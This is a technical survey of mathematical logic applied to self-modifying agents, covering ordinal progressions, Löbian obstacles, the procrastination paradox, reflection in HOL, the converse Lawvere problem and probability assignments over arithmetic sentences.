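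Alan Turing (1939) and Solomon Feferman (1962) studied sequences of theories indexed by ordinals. Each theory extends the previous one with a statement that the previous one is consistent, or with a reflection principle for it. At limit ordinals such as ω, which have no immediate predecessor, the theory is the union of all earlier ones. A machine must be able to list each theory's axioms, so the construction uses notations, which are programs that generate the ordinals, instead of the ordinals themselves.

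Turing showed that every true Π1 sentence is provable at stage ω + 1, given a suitable notation for ω. Feferman showed that with uniform reflection every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some stage. An agent still could not learn all of arithmetic by repeatedly trusting its current theory, and the proof of Turing's result shows why. Let ∀x A(x) be a true Π1 sentence.

1. A program lists the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and before each one it checks another case of A. Let L be the union of the theories it lists, and let L⁺ be L with the axiom Con(L).
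2. If the program ever finds a counterexample to A, it adds L⁺ to its list. (By the recursion theorem, it can refer to its own list.)
3. L⁺ proves that if there is a counterexample, then L contains L⁺ and so proves Con(L). By Gödel's second theorem L would then be inconsistent, which contradicts the axiom Con(L).
4. L⁺ therefore proves ∀x A(x).

The sentence is true, so the program never finds a counterexample and is a correct notation for ω. If the sentence were false, the program would not be a notation for any ordinal. To know the notation is correct, one must already know the sentence is true. Torkel Franzén, who wrote a book on these progressions in 2004, stressed that they do not explain how anyone could come to know the truths they prove.

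For the tiling problem, the progressions give longer countdowns. An agent at stage ω can approve a successor at any finite stage, so nobody has to fix the number of rewrites in advance. But every countdown still ends, because descending sequences of ordinals are finite. Rosko (2026), in *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution*, proves that no computable policy for climbing by adding consistency statements brings the process to an end, provided that all the added statements are consistent together.

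### Endless descents

Theories do not need ordinal labels, so there might still be an infinite sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each theory proves the next one trustworthy. (Higher-numbered theories are now weaker.) Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a "waterfall", in which Tₙ is PA together with the reflection principle for Tₙ₊₁. Although each theory is defined in terms of the next, exactly one sequence satisfies the definition, according to Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*.

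The theories in this simple waterfall are inconsistent, because PA proves from the definition that every Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). Let σ be the sentence "some Tₙ is consistent".

1. Reason in PA + σ, and take a consistent Tₙ.
2. Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), so it proves σ.
3. Tₙ also contains PA. Since Tₙ is consistent, PA + σ is consistent.
4. PA + σ has now proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and PA proves ¬σ.
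5. T₀ contains PA, so it proves that T₁ is inconsistent. It also proves Con(T₁), so it contradicts itself, and the same goes for every later theory.

An endless descent must therefore be one that PA cannot verify all at once. Łełyk and Walsh credit this result to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay, who also showed that such descents exist, even among sound theories. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives an example that came out of a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC", and define

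Tₙ = PA + [ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)].

If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove ψ(n) for each particular n by checking that number, so each Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). But "ψ(n) for every n" is the statement that ZFC is consistent, which PA does not prove. The argument above fails because it needs that general statement at step 2, where n is arbitrary.

We still need to show that the theories are consistent.

1. Work in ZFC and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a least n for which ψ(n) is false.
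2. For this n, the extra axiom of Tₙ is trivially true, and PA can prove it. So Tₙ is equivalent to PA.
3. Tₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to PA + Con(PA), Tₙ₋₂ adds the consistency of that theory, and so on up to T₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent.
4. ZFC has therefore proved that if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent.
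5. Now suppose that T₀ really were inconsistent. ZFC could check the contradiction, so by step 4 it would prove its own consistency and would be inconsistent.

So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. T₀ proves Con(T₁), and a consistent extension of PA proves no false Π1 sentence, so T₁ is also consistent. The same argument shows that every later theory in the sequence is consistent. Each Tₙ is therefore sound, because the only axiom it adds to PA is true.

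The drawback is that each theory proves only a limited reflection principle for the next. From Con(Tₙ₊₁), Tₙ can infer that the Π1 theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true, but not that its more complex theorems are. Fallenstein points out that this is enough for a goal such as "do not destroy the world", if a computation can determine whether the world still exists at each time t, but not for a goal that something should happen eventually. The theories also get weaker, since Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁) and Tₙ₊₁ does not. But the loss is small by one standard measure, the proof-theoretic ordinal. This ordinal never rises along the sequence, and ordinals cannot decrease forever, so from some point on it stays the same.

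Discounting extends this approach to more goals. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that gives later time steps less and less weight, so that the total weight is finite. To show that an action is at least as good as the fallback, it suffices to show that for all t and t′, the action's discounted utility up to t, plus the maximum possible discounted utility after t, is at least the fallback's discounted utility up to t′. If the quantities are computable rational numbers, this is a Π1 sentence.

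How far could the limited trust be extended? Call a theory n-consistent if it is consistent with every true Πn sentence, or equivalently if it proves no false Σn sentence. Łełyk and Walsh survey which endless sequences a computer can list:

| What each theory proves about the next | Do endless sequences exist? |
|---|---|
| It is consistent | Yes, even with sound theories |
| It is 1-consistent | Yes, with 1-consistent theories |
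| It is 2-consistent | Not with 2-consistent theories |
| Every instance of uniform reflection | Yes, but only with unsound theories |

The proof for the third row is much like the argument against the simple waterfall. The claim that every theory in the sequence proves the next one 2-consistent is Π2, because it asserts that for every n a proof exists. If T₀ is 2-consistent, we can add this true claim to T₀ without contradiction. T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent, so T₀ is consistent with the claim that a sequence of this kind starts at T₁. A weak theory with the axiom that such a sequence exists can carry out this reasoning and so prove its own consistency, which is impossible if the axiom is true. The argument does not apply to the second row, because a 1-consistent theory is guaranteed to be consistent only with true Π1 sentences.

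These results use very little ordinal theory beyond the fact that every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. They depend much more on the arithmetical hierarchy, because the number of quantifiers in a goal determines whether an agent can trust an infinite sequence of successors with that goal.

### The procrastination paradox

The last row of the table includes a repaired waterfall by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, which is consistent but proves falsehoods. An agent that used it could put off an important task for ever. Suppose the goal is that somebody presses a button at least once, no matter when. On day n, an agent that uses Tₙ looks for a proof in Tₙ that some agent will press the button on a later day. If it finds one, it leaves the button alone. Otherwise it presses it. The agent can reason as follows:

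1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or find a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will.
2. If Tₙ₊₁ proves it, it is true, by the reflection principle.
3. Either way, somebody will press the button after today, so there is no need to press it now.

If the agents search for long enough, every one of them finds this proof, and nobody ever presses the button. Each Tₙ then proves a false Σ1 sentence. Tₙ is still consistent, because it has models in which an agent presses the button on a day whose number is nonstandard.

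Fallenstein and Soares observe that the informal argument needs only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, and nothing specific to proofs. They describe the Löbian obstacle as what resolves the paradox in ZFC. If an agent and its successor both use ZFC, the agent cannot take step 2, so it presses the button. Fallenstein's sound sequence also blocks step 2, because "somebody will press the button" is a Σ1 sentence. With a sequence from the second row of the table, the step is valid, but some agent's search must reach its limit before it finds the proof. Otherwise the theories would prove a false Σ1 sentence and so would not be 1-consistent.

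People disagree about whether the paradox should worry anyone. A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds it hard to take seriously, since many reasoning systems fail on infinite decision problems and infinite situations seem unlikely to arise. But an agent that postpones a task because it trusts its own future reasoning makes a recognisable mistake on the first day, and the infinite horizon only means that nothing later corrects it.

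### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed a way to keep the same theory from one agent to the next. Add to PA a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number. Call the new theory P, and give it the following axiom for every formula φ(κ):

κ > 0 → [Prov(P, φ(κ)) → φ(κ − 1)].

So if P proves something about κ, it may conclude the same about κ − 1. The name "parametric polymorphism" comes from programming, where it describes code that works the same way for any type of data.

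Every theorem of P is true whichever natural number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true because their condition fails, so all the theorems are true. If κ is 1, the axioms require only that every theorem be true when κ is 0, which we have just shown. The same argument applies when κ is 2, and so on.

To use P, an agent needs a criterion that mentions κ. Suppose it acts only if it finds a proof in P that its action will lead to no disaster in the next κ steps, and otherwise shuts down harmlessly. It is considering building a successor that will take over after one harmless step and follow the same rule, so the successor will act only if P proves that its action is safe for κ steps. If κ > 0, the new axioms let the agent conclude that the successor's action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the harmless step before the handover gives the κ steps the rule requires. If κ =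 0, there is nothing to prove. The agent can therefore approve the successor, and the successor can approve another in the same way.

According to a reply in the discussion of *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, no agent, however distant, will find that κ has run out and that it has no trust left, because such an agent never discovers anything about κ. P cannot prove even that κ > 0, since the axiom for φ = ⊥ would then give a proof of P's own consistency. This is also the method's weakness. We can see from outside that the guarantee holds for every value of κ, so no disaster will ever happen. But the agent can prove only that the next κ steps are safe, and it cannot rule out that κ is 0.

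### Checks other than proofs

A self-improving agent might use a test suite or a reward model in place of a proof checker. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) model any such check as a gate, a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. In the simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. No gate accepts every update that raises this score and rejects all others.

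For the proof, let p be a program that scores 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a program q that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0, so the gate has accepted an update that is no improvement. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. No randomised gate can always halt and give the right answer at least two thirds of the time either, because a deterministic gate could then simulate all its possible coin tosses and always be right by taking the majority answer.

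Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Their theorem rules out only gates that never make either kind of mistake. A gate that rejects every update never accepts a bad one, and neither does an agent that requires proofs in a sound theory. The Löbian obstacle shows more specifically what such caution can exclude. The program q is built to defeat the gate, whereas a proof-based agent can fail to approve an honest copy of itself.

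A gate can be exact if it considers a fixed number of proposed programs and scores them only on what they do within a fixed number of steps, since it can then run them all. But this short-run score may differ from the true score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the short-run score and lower the true one.

To avoid the Löbian obstacle, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts a similar restriction and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Limited claims about consistency are easier to prove. Rosko notes that strong theories have fairly short proofs that they contain no contradiction of at most n symbols. Such claims may be harder to prove about a successor that uses a stronger theory. Pavel Pudlák has conjectured that T has no comparably short proofs of them for T + Con(T). Rosko shows that, for theories with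 finitely many axioms, this conjecture would imply NP ≠ coNP, a conjecture in complexity theory that itself implies P ≠ NP.

### Does a real agent need proofs?

People trust colleagues, and engineers trust new software, without proving anything about them. Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they defend their model by arguing that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code. They expect a self-improving system to use logic when it needs to be very sure of something about its next version. They also expect similar problems to appear without proofs, and a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and others does have the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

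The first reason applies only when near-certainty about code is available. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence in what the program will do before any proof is available. The second reason is stronger because it rests on a worked example, but one failed system does not show that every probabilistic approach will fail.

Recent work on tiling has mostly moved to agents that maximise expected utility. A 2025 theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport gives conditions under which an updateless agent has no reason to modify itself, but it assumes that the agent is logically omniscient. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens one part of this assumption, that the agent knows its future self will choose the best action. If the agent's estimate of that choice is off by ε in expected utility, self-modification can look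 better than it is by at most ε. This error disappears only if the agent learns to predict itself better. Demski is now studying when one logical inductor, a reasoner that uses logical induction, should trust another. In the model described in *Abram Demski*, a profile from the AI safety training programme MATS, one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents the progress of AI.

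## Set theory, from everyday notation to inaccessible cardinals

Most research on agents uses set theory only as a language. A function from A to B is a set of pairs, A × B is the set of all pairs with one member from each, and a set is countable if some list a₀, a₁, a₂, … contains all its members. Sentences and programs are countable, because each has a code number, so a reasoner can go through them one at a time. By Cantor's diagonal argument, there are uncountably many functions that assign a probability to every sentence, so most of them are uncomputable.

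The axiom of choice, the C in ZFC, states that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each. Often an explicit rule makes the axiom unnecessary. For example, if the members are natural numbers, we can pick the smallest member of each set.

Set theory is also a source of strong axioms. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent from proving that its own theory is trustworthy. A stronger theory can prove this about a weaker one, and adding axioms about very large sets produces stronger theories.

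### The cumulative hierarchy and inaccessible cardinals

In ZFC, every set appears at some stage of the cumulative hierarchy. Stage V₀ is empty, and each successor stage V_{α+1} consists of all subsets of V_α. At a limit ordinal such as ω, the stage is the union of all earlier stages. The stages V₁ to V₅ have 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 members. V_ω contains every natural number but no infinite set, and V_{ω+1} contains every set of natural numbers.

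Some stages are models of much of set theory. V_{ω+ω} satisfies every axiom of ZFC except replacement, which states that if a rule replaces each member of a set with some object, the results form a set. Replacement fails in V_{ω+ω} for the rule that replaces each natural number n with V_{ω+n}. The results all belong to V_{ω+ω}, but the set of them first appears one stage later.

A cardinal measures the size of a set. An uncountable cardinal κ is inaccessible, or "strongly inaccessible", if it meets two conditions:

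- If a set has fewer than κ members, it also has fewer than κ subsets.
- The union of fewer than κ sets, each with fewer than κ members, has fewer than κ members.

The size of the natural numbers meets both conditions, since a finite set has finitely many subsets and a finite union of finite sets is finite. It fails to be inaccessible only because the definition requires an uncountable cardinal. An inaccessible cardinal can't be reached from smaller cardinals, just as infinity can't be reached from the finite numbers.

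If κ is inaccessible, V_κ is a model of ZFC. So if ZFC proved that an inaccessible cardinal exists, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out unless ZFC is inconsistent. Set theorists who use inaccessible cardinals therefore assume their existence as an additional axiom.

### Higher-order logic

Higher-order logic (HOL) is the logic of several widely used theorem provers, programs that help people write proofs and check every step. Every expression in it has a type. The basic types are truth values and individuals, and for any types α and β there is a type of functions from α to β. A set of numbers is a function from numbers to truth values. Variables can have any type, so induction is a single sentence instead of PA's infinite schema:

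∀P [P(0) ∧ ∀n (P(n) → P(n + 1)) → ∀n P(n)].

HOL also has an axiom of infinity. It states that some function from individuals to individuals never takes the same value twice yet misses at least one individual. No finite collection has such a function.

In the standard interpretation of HOL, each type is a set, and the function type A → B contains every function from A to B. The semantics of HOL is therefore part of set theory.

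### A reflection principle in a working theorem prover

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a reflection principle in the theorem prover HOL4. The method uses two copies of the logic. The prover works in outer HOL and proves statements there about inner HOL, as PA proves statements about codes of proofs. The argument has five steps.

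1. Kumar and others had already proved a soundness theorem in outer HOL: if inner HOL proves a sentence, the sentence is true in every model of inner HOL. These models consist of sets, so the theorem assumes a type μ whose members behave like sets.
2. Assume that μ has the size of an inaccessible cardinal. A set of that size has exactly as many members as it has subsets smaller than itself. We can therefore match each member of μ with one of these subsets and treat the subset's elements as its elements. The resulting membership relation satisfies the axioms of set theory that the soundness theorem requires.
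3. Use these sets to build a model of inner HOL that contains a copy of every outer type a given sentence φ mentions.
4. Prove that ⌜φ⌝, the inner copy of φ, is true in this model exactly when φ holds. The software does this automatically, starting with the smallest parts of φ.
5. Suppose inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝. By soundness, ⌜φ⌝ is true in the model, so by step 4, φ holds.

Step 4 requires most of the work. Without it, we could infer nothing about φ from the truth of ⌜φ⌝ in some model, because the inner symbol for "the next number" might stand for a different function in that model.

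For each φ, outer HOL proves that if μ is inaccessible and larger than the type of individuals, and inner HOL proves φ, then φ holds. The software can produce this theorem even when φ is false, in which case the theorem implies that inner HOL does not prove φ. This is consistent with Löb's theorem because only outer HOL has the assumption about μ. The statement φ must not mention μ, because the construction would then require μ to be smaller than itself.

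Fallenstein and Kumar also implement uniform reflection, since an agent doesn't know in advance which successor it will have to assess.

### Agents that replace themselves repeatedly

An operating system might be able to replace itself with a new version but be required never to overwrite a certain file. If the new version has to keep the old replacement mechanism, the designers need to verify that mechanism only once. If the system instead accepts any new version that comes with a proof of safety, even one with a different replacement mechanism, it needs a reflection principle, like the agents in the previous section. If the new version also accepts replacements that come with such proofs, its own proof of safety needs a reflection principle too, inside inner HOL.

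One inaccessible cardinal is not enough for this. It lets outer HOL trust proofs from the ordinary axioms of HOL, but those axioms do not provide inner HOL with one. If inner HOL assumes an inaccessible cardinal, outer HOL needs a second, larger one. In general, trusting proofs that assume n nested inaccessible cardinals requires n + 1.

This looks like the countdown from the previous section, and the remedy resembles parametric polymorphism. Let LCA(t) be the assumption that μ is the largest of t nested inaccessible cardinals. (For t = 0, it states only that μ is at least as large as the type of individuals.) Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v and its successors behave safely for t updates. The reflection principle is then:

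If inner HOL proves "for all t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)", then for all t, LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

Reflection uses up one cardinal, but installing version v also uses up one update. To show that the current system is safe for t + 1 updates, we only need to know that each version it accepts is safe for t updates. Since the number of cardinals and the number of updates both fall by one, every version can use the same criterion for its successor.

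The first system still needs LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that a Mahlo cardinal would provide this. They describe a Mahlo cardinal as an inaccessible cardinal κ with κ inaccessible cardinals up to and including itself, although the standard definition requires more. Both conditions are far stronger than necessary, since an inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals below it suffices.

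### Are inaccessible cardinals necessary?

Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge that a single use of reflection needs much less than an inaccessible cardinal. They chose that assumption because set theorists know it well. In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) identify more exactly what HOL lacks when it is used to reason about a copy of itself. They use the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to study a core of HOL without type variables.

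HOL proves that its copy without the axiom of infinity is consistent, using a model with one individual. Gödel's theorem does not apply, because this copy contains no arithmetic. HOL can even prove that the copy remains consistent when all the sentences "there are at least n individuals" are added, since each finite set of them has a finite model and the whole set is therefore consistent by compactness. HOL cannot prove the copy consistent with the axiom of infinity added. A standard model would then have to contain an infinite set, its set of subsets, the set of subsets of that, and so on, and HOL does not prove that any one type is large enough for all of them.

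The missing type is small by the standards of set theory. In Benzmüller and Kirchner's model, every type belongs to V_{ω+ω}, so ZFC proves HOL consistent without large cardinals. Higher levels of the hierarchy, such as V_{ω+ω+ω}, would probably support repeated replacement too, and ZFC proves that they exist. The construction needs a sequence of ever larger universes, and inaccessible cardinals are a convenient way to provide them.

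Some self-replacing systems avoid the ladder. Fallenstein and Kumar compare their design with Milawa, a theorem prover that accepts a new proof checker if the old one could already prove everything the new one can. Milawa therefore does not have to establish that its theorems are true, but a new checker can only make proofs faster, not prove new theorems. No such guarantee covers the whole machine, because trust in a prover also depends on its programming language, compiler, operating system and hardware (*Developments in Formal Proofs*, 2014).

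### A space of agents that contains every policy

A question about agents led to much more advanced set theory. Suppose an agent observes one other agent and then chooses between two actions at random. Its policy maps each agent it might observe to the probability, in [0, 1], of choosing the first action. Let X be the space of all agents. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) requires that small changes in an agent cause only small changes in its policy, and that every continuous policy is the policy of some agent. The problem is whether there is a topological space X with a continuous function from X onto [0, 1]^X, the space of all continuous functions from X to [0, 1].

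This is the converse Lawvere problem. If such an X exists, Lawvere's theorem implies that every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. This is true by the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem, so the usual diagonal argument does not rule X out. The argument does rule out a corresponding space for the circle, because rotating a circle leaves no point fixed. Garrabrant uses this as a test for proposed constructions, since any that would work equally well for the circle must be wrong.

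The interval [0, 1] is not a solution. The space of continuous functions from [0, 1] to itself is not compact, because no subsequence of x, x², x³, … converges uniformly. A continuous function on [0, 1] has a compact image, so it cannot map onto that space. The continuity requirement is debatable. A commenter on Garrabrant's post notes that in Matching Pennies, where one player wins by matching the other's coin, the best reply jumps when the opponent's probability of heads passes one half.

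McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, answers that no such X exists. The proof assumes that one exists and shrinks it using an inner model and a Skolem hull. An inner model is a part of the universe of sets that satisfies the axioms by itself. A Skolem hull starts with a few objects and adds an example for every true statement that something exists. McCallum then takes a limited collection S of sets of natural numbers that is closed under computation. Lawvere's proof constructs its fixed points explicitly, so every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself with a code in S should have a fixed point in S. McCallum argues that one of these functions has no fixed point in S.

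No such function exists. Let f be any continuous function from [0, 1] to itself with a code in S. If f has a rational fixed point, S contains it. Otherwise, a computation can determine whether f(x) lies above or below x for each rational x, and can close in on a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval. S is closed under computation, so it contains this fixed point too. The theorem McCallum adapts gives functions without computable fixed points, but they are functions on the square, where halving does not work.

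The preprint also claims a positive result if X, the set of strings of 0s and 1s whose length is the first uncountable ordinal, may have one topology as the space of agents and another as the space of things they observe. According to McCallum, the proof does not essentially depend on the assumption that the target space can shrink continuously to a point. The circle meets all the other conditions, so the proof fails Garrabrant's test.

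Web searches find no journal version, independent check or published refutation of the preprint. The October 2026 edition of *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) describes the preprint's results but does not reproduce the proofs. Since neither argument works as written, the original question appears to be open.

*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (Eisenstat, 2017) gives a positive answer to a version of the question that replaces continuity with computability relative to a reflective oracle. Such an oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. A single list of programs then covers every function from the natural numbers to [0, 1] that is computable in this sense. Brouwer's theorem follows, but the argument is circular because the proof that reflective oracles exist relies on a generalisation of that theorem.

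*The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) changes the logic instead. It constructs a topos, a mathematical universe with its own logic, where the natural numbers map onto the set of all functions from the natural numbers to [0, 1]. This is the property Garrabrant asked for, with the natural numbers as X, and Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's in a few lines. But the topos violates the axiom of countable choice and the law that every statement is either true or false.

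Neither HOL reflection nor McCallum's preprint uses forcing, the main method for proving that ZFC leaves a question undecided. Other advanced parts of set theory have a minor role in discussions of Garrabrant's problem. Descriptive set theory, which studies definable sets in spaces like the real line, comes up in a comment on how a negative answer for such spaces would also rule out a computable solution. Infinitary combinatorics comes up where McCallum considers smaller spaces of agents and suggests a new axiom, that every tree of uncountable height with only countably many nodes at each level has an uncountable branch. A construction Nachman Aronszajn found in the 1930s refutes this axiom in ZFC, so the axiom could help only in a weaker theory.

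## Probabilities for mathematical sentences as measures on models

Proof-based agents divide sentences into those they have proved, those they have refuted and the rest. Probabilities allow finer distinctions among the rest. A coherent probability assignment over PA is a function P that gives each sentence a number from 0 to 1 and meets two conditions:

- If PA proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

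The other familiar laws follow. For example, P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ), because PA proves both φ ∨ ¬φ and ¬(φ ∧ ¬φ). If PA proves φ → ψ, then it also proves ¬(φ ∧ ¬ψ), so P(φ) + P(¬ψ) ≤ 1 and therefore P(φ) ≤ P(ψ).

### The space of complete theories

Every coherent assignment comes from a probability distribution over models of PA. The sentences true in a model of PA form a consistent complete theory that extends PA, and every such theory has a model. Distinguishing between models with the same true sentences doesn't affect the probability of any sentence, so we can distribute probability over complete theories instead.

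Suppose, for example, that we toss a fair coin and choose true arithmetic if it lands heads, or the set of all sentences true in M, the nonstandard model of PA + □⊥ from an earlier section, if it lands tails. Let P(φ) be the probability that the chosen theory contains φ. Then every theorem of PA has probability 1, and ¬□⊥, which expresses that PA is consistent, has probability ½.

Let μ be a probability measure on the set of consistent complete extensions of PA, and let [φ] be the set of those extensions that contain φ. Then P(φ) = μ([φ]) is coherent. Constructing μ from a coherent P takes four steps.

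1. Let μ([φ]) = P(φ). This is unambiguous. If [φ] = [ψ], then φ and ψ are true in the same models of PA, so PA proves them equivalent and P gives them the same probability.
2. By the second condition on P, μ is finitely additive: the measure of a finite union of sets that do not overlap is the sum of their measures.
3. A measure must also be countably additive, which is the same requirement for infinite sequences. Suppose [φ] is the union of the non-overlapping sets [φ₁], [φ₂], [φ₃] and so on. Then no model of PA makes φ true and every φᵢ false. By compactness, finitely many of the sets already cover [φ], so all the others are empty. The infinite sum is a finite sum followed by zeros.
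4. Carathéodory's extension theorem, a standard result of measure theory, then extends μ in exactly one way to every set we can build from the sets [φ] by complements and countable unions.

Probability theorists normally assume countable additivity as an axiom, and some philosophers reject it because experience is always finite. Here it follows from compactness. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Ng and colleagues carry out the same construction for higher-order logic. They interpret the logic so that a function type need not contain every function, because compactness holds under that interpretation. They note that compactness is the only property of the logic that most of their results need.

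Jerzy Łoś studied probabilities on sentences in 1955, and Haim Gaifman proved in 1964 that they correspond to measures on complete theories. Two years later Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended the approach to languages with infinitely long sentences. Gaifman and Snir (1982) call the models "worlds" and stress that the approach is compatible with ordinary probability theory. The language adds structure to the ordinary theory, which they use to define, for instance, a random world.

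### Drawing a theory at random

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) builds a coherent probability assignment by drawing sentences at random. The process adds each sentence to a theory unless it contradicts the sentences already there, and it never stops. P(φ) is the probability that φ is eventually added. Demski starts with no axioms, but the process can also start from PA.

For example, let A be ¬□⊥, "PA is consistent", and let B be ¬□□⊥, "PA does not prove its own inconsistency". B implies A, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. PA decides neither sentence, and A is compatible with ¬B. Suppose the generator draws 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 1 = 3, A and B with probability 0.2 each, and ¬A and ¬B with probability 0.1 each. The table shows one possible run.

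| Draw | Sentence | Chance of this draw | What happens | Chance that A is in the final theory | Chance that B is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 7/9 | 5/9 |
| 1 | 1 + 1 = 3 | 0.2 | Discarded, since PA refutes it | 7/9 | 5/9 |
| 2 | ¬B | 0.1 | Kept | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 0.2 | Discarded, since it contradicts ¬B | 2/3 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 0.2 | Kept | 1 | 0 |

The two sentences about 1 + 1 don't affect the 7/9, so we can ignore them. The first of the other four to appear is A or B, each with probability 1/3. In both cases A ends up in the theory, because ¬A can no longer be added and A will eventually appear. With probability 1/6 the first is ¬B. Then A and ¬A are both still possible, and A appears before ¬A with probability 2/3. The total is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 × 2/3 = 7/9.

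Demski's own generator builds sentences symbol by symbol from a random grammar, so it can produce every sentence and tends to produce short ones. The process eventually draws every theorem of PA and keeps it, because a theorem never contradicts a consistent theory that extends PA, so every theorem has probability 1. For every sentence φ, the process eventually adds either φ or ¬φ, so the final theory is complete. Any sentence that PA does not refute has positive probability, because it might be the first one drawn.

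No program can run this process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a sentence contradicts the earlier ones. Demski approximates P(φ) by simulating the process in repeated rounds. In each round, a program draws sentences until it gets φ or ¬φ, and records which. After each draw in round t, it searches for a contradiction for only t steps, and if it finds one, it removes the latest sentence. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so rounds that miss one become rare. The proportion of rounds that end with φ therefore approaches P(φ), which makes P limit-computable.

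### No coherent assignment is computable

Limit-computability is the best one can get here, in the sense that no program computes a coherent assignment over PA. This follows from the fact that no program separates the theorems of PA from the refutable sentences. The weaker fact that no program decides which sentences are theorems is not enough, because P may also give probability 1 to sentences that PA leaves undecided.

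1. Suppose a program computes P to any accuracy we ask for. Given φ, compute P(φ) to within ¼, and accept φ if the result is above ½. Otherwise reject it. This procedure accepts every theorem, since P gives it 1, and rejects every refutable sentence, since P gives it 0. It may do either with an undecided sentence.
2. The procedure always halts, so PA represents it. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence E is provably equivalent to "the procedure rejects E".
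3. If the procedure accepts E, then PA proves that it does, and so proves ¬E. E is therefore refutable, and the procedure should have rejected it.
4. If the procedure rejects E, then PA proves that it does, and so proves E. E is therefore a theorem, and the procedure should have accepted it.

A coherent reasoner is certain of the output of any program that halts, and can be uncertain only about sentences that PA leaves undecided. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues compare a coherent probability assignment to what a reasoner would believe after thinking forever. Soares similarly writes in the guide to MIRI's research that Gaifman's measures express uncertainty about which model is the right one, and assume that anyone who knows the model knows all its consequences.

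In an example of Gaifman's that Demski quotes, the seventeenth-century mathematician Marin Mersenne believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, which was proved false in 1903. Together with Mersenne's beliefs about multiplication, this claim implies that 0 = 1, so a coherent reasoner would have given the claim probability 0 from the start. In 2004 Gaifman proposed assigning probabilities only to a finite set of sentences, and requiring them to respect only deductions whose every step lies in the set. Someone who has not considered the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 can then reasonably be unsure whether it is prime, but the proposal doesn't determine what probability they should assign.

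### The Gaifman condition

Let φ(x) be a formula about numbers. The probability of φ(0) ∧ … ∧ φ(n) can only fall as n grows, and it never falls below the probability of ∀x φ(x), which implies all these conjunctions. The Gaifman condition requires the two to meet:

P(∀x φ(x)) = lim P(φ(0) ∧ … ∧ φ(n)) as n → ∞.

The Gaifman condition requires the probability of ∀x φ(x) to equal the limit of the probabilities of φ(0) ∧ … ∧ φ(n) as n grows. Countable additivity does not guarantee this. It implies only that the limit is the measure of the set of theories that contain every φ(n). Some of these theories may also contain ¬∀x φ(x), and in any model of such a theory, every counterexample to φ is a nonstandard element. The Gaifman condition fails for φ exactly when the set of theories of this kind has positive probability.

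The six-sentence example already violates it. A is the universal statement that no number codes a proof of ⊥. PA proves each instance, so every instance has probability 1, but A has probability 7/9. The other 2/9 is assigned to theories whose models contain a nonstandard "proof" of ⊥. Checking more numbers cannot raise the probability of A, because the instances were already certain. Demski acknowledges that under the full prior, too, the probability of a generalisation does not approach 1 as its instances accumulate.

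For PA, only one coherent assignment satisfies the Gaifman condition, the one that gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false sentence probability 0. The proof is by induction on the number of quantifiers. PA correctly decides every sentence without quantifiers. If ∀x φ(x) is true and all its instances have probability 1, then so do their finite conjunctions, and by the Gaifman condition so does ∀x φ(x). If ∃x φ(x) is true, some instance has probability 1 and implies it, so ∃x φ(x) also has probability 1. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines this assignment, so it is not limit-computable, and no finite number of levels of halting oracles is enough to compute it.

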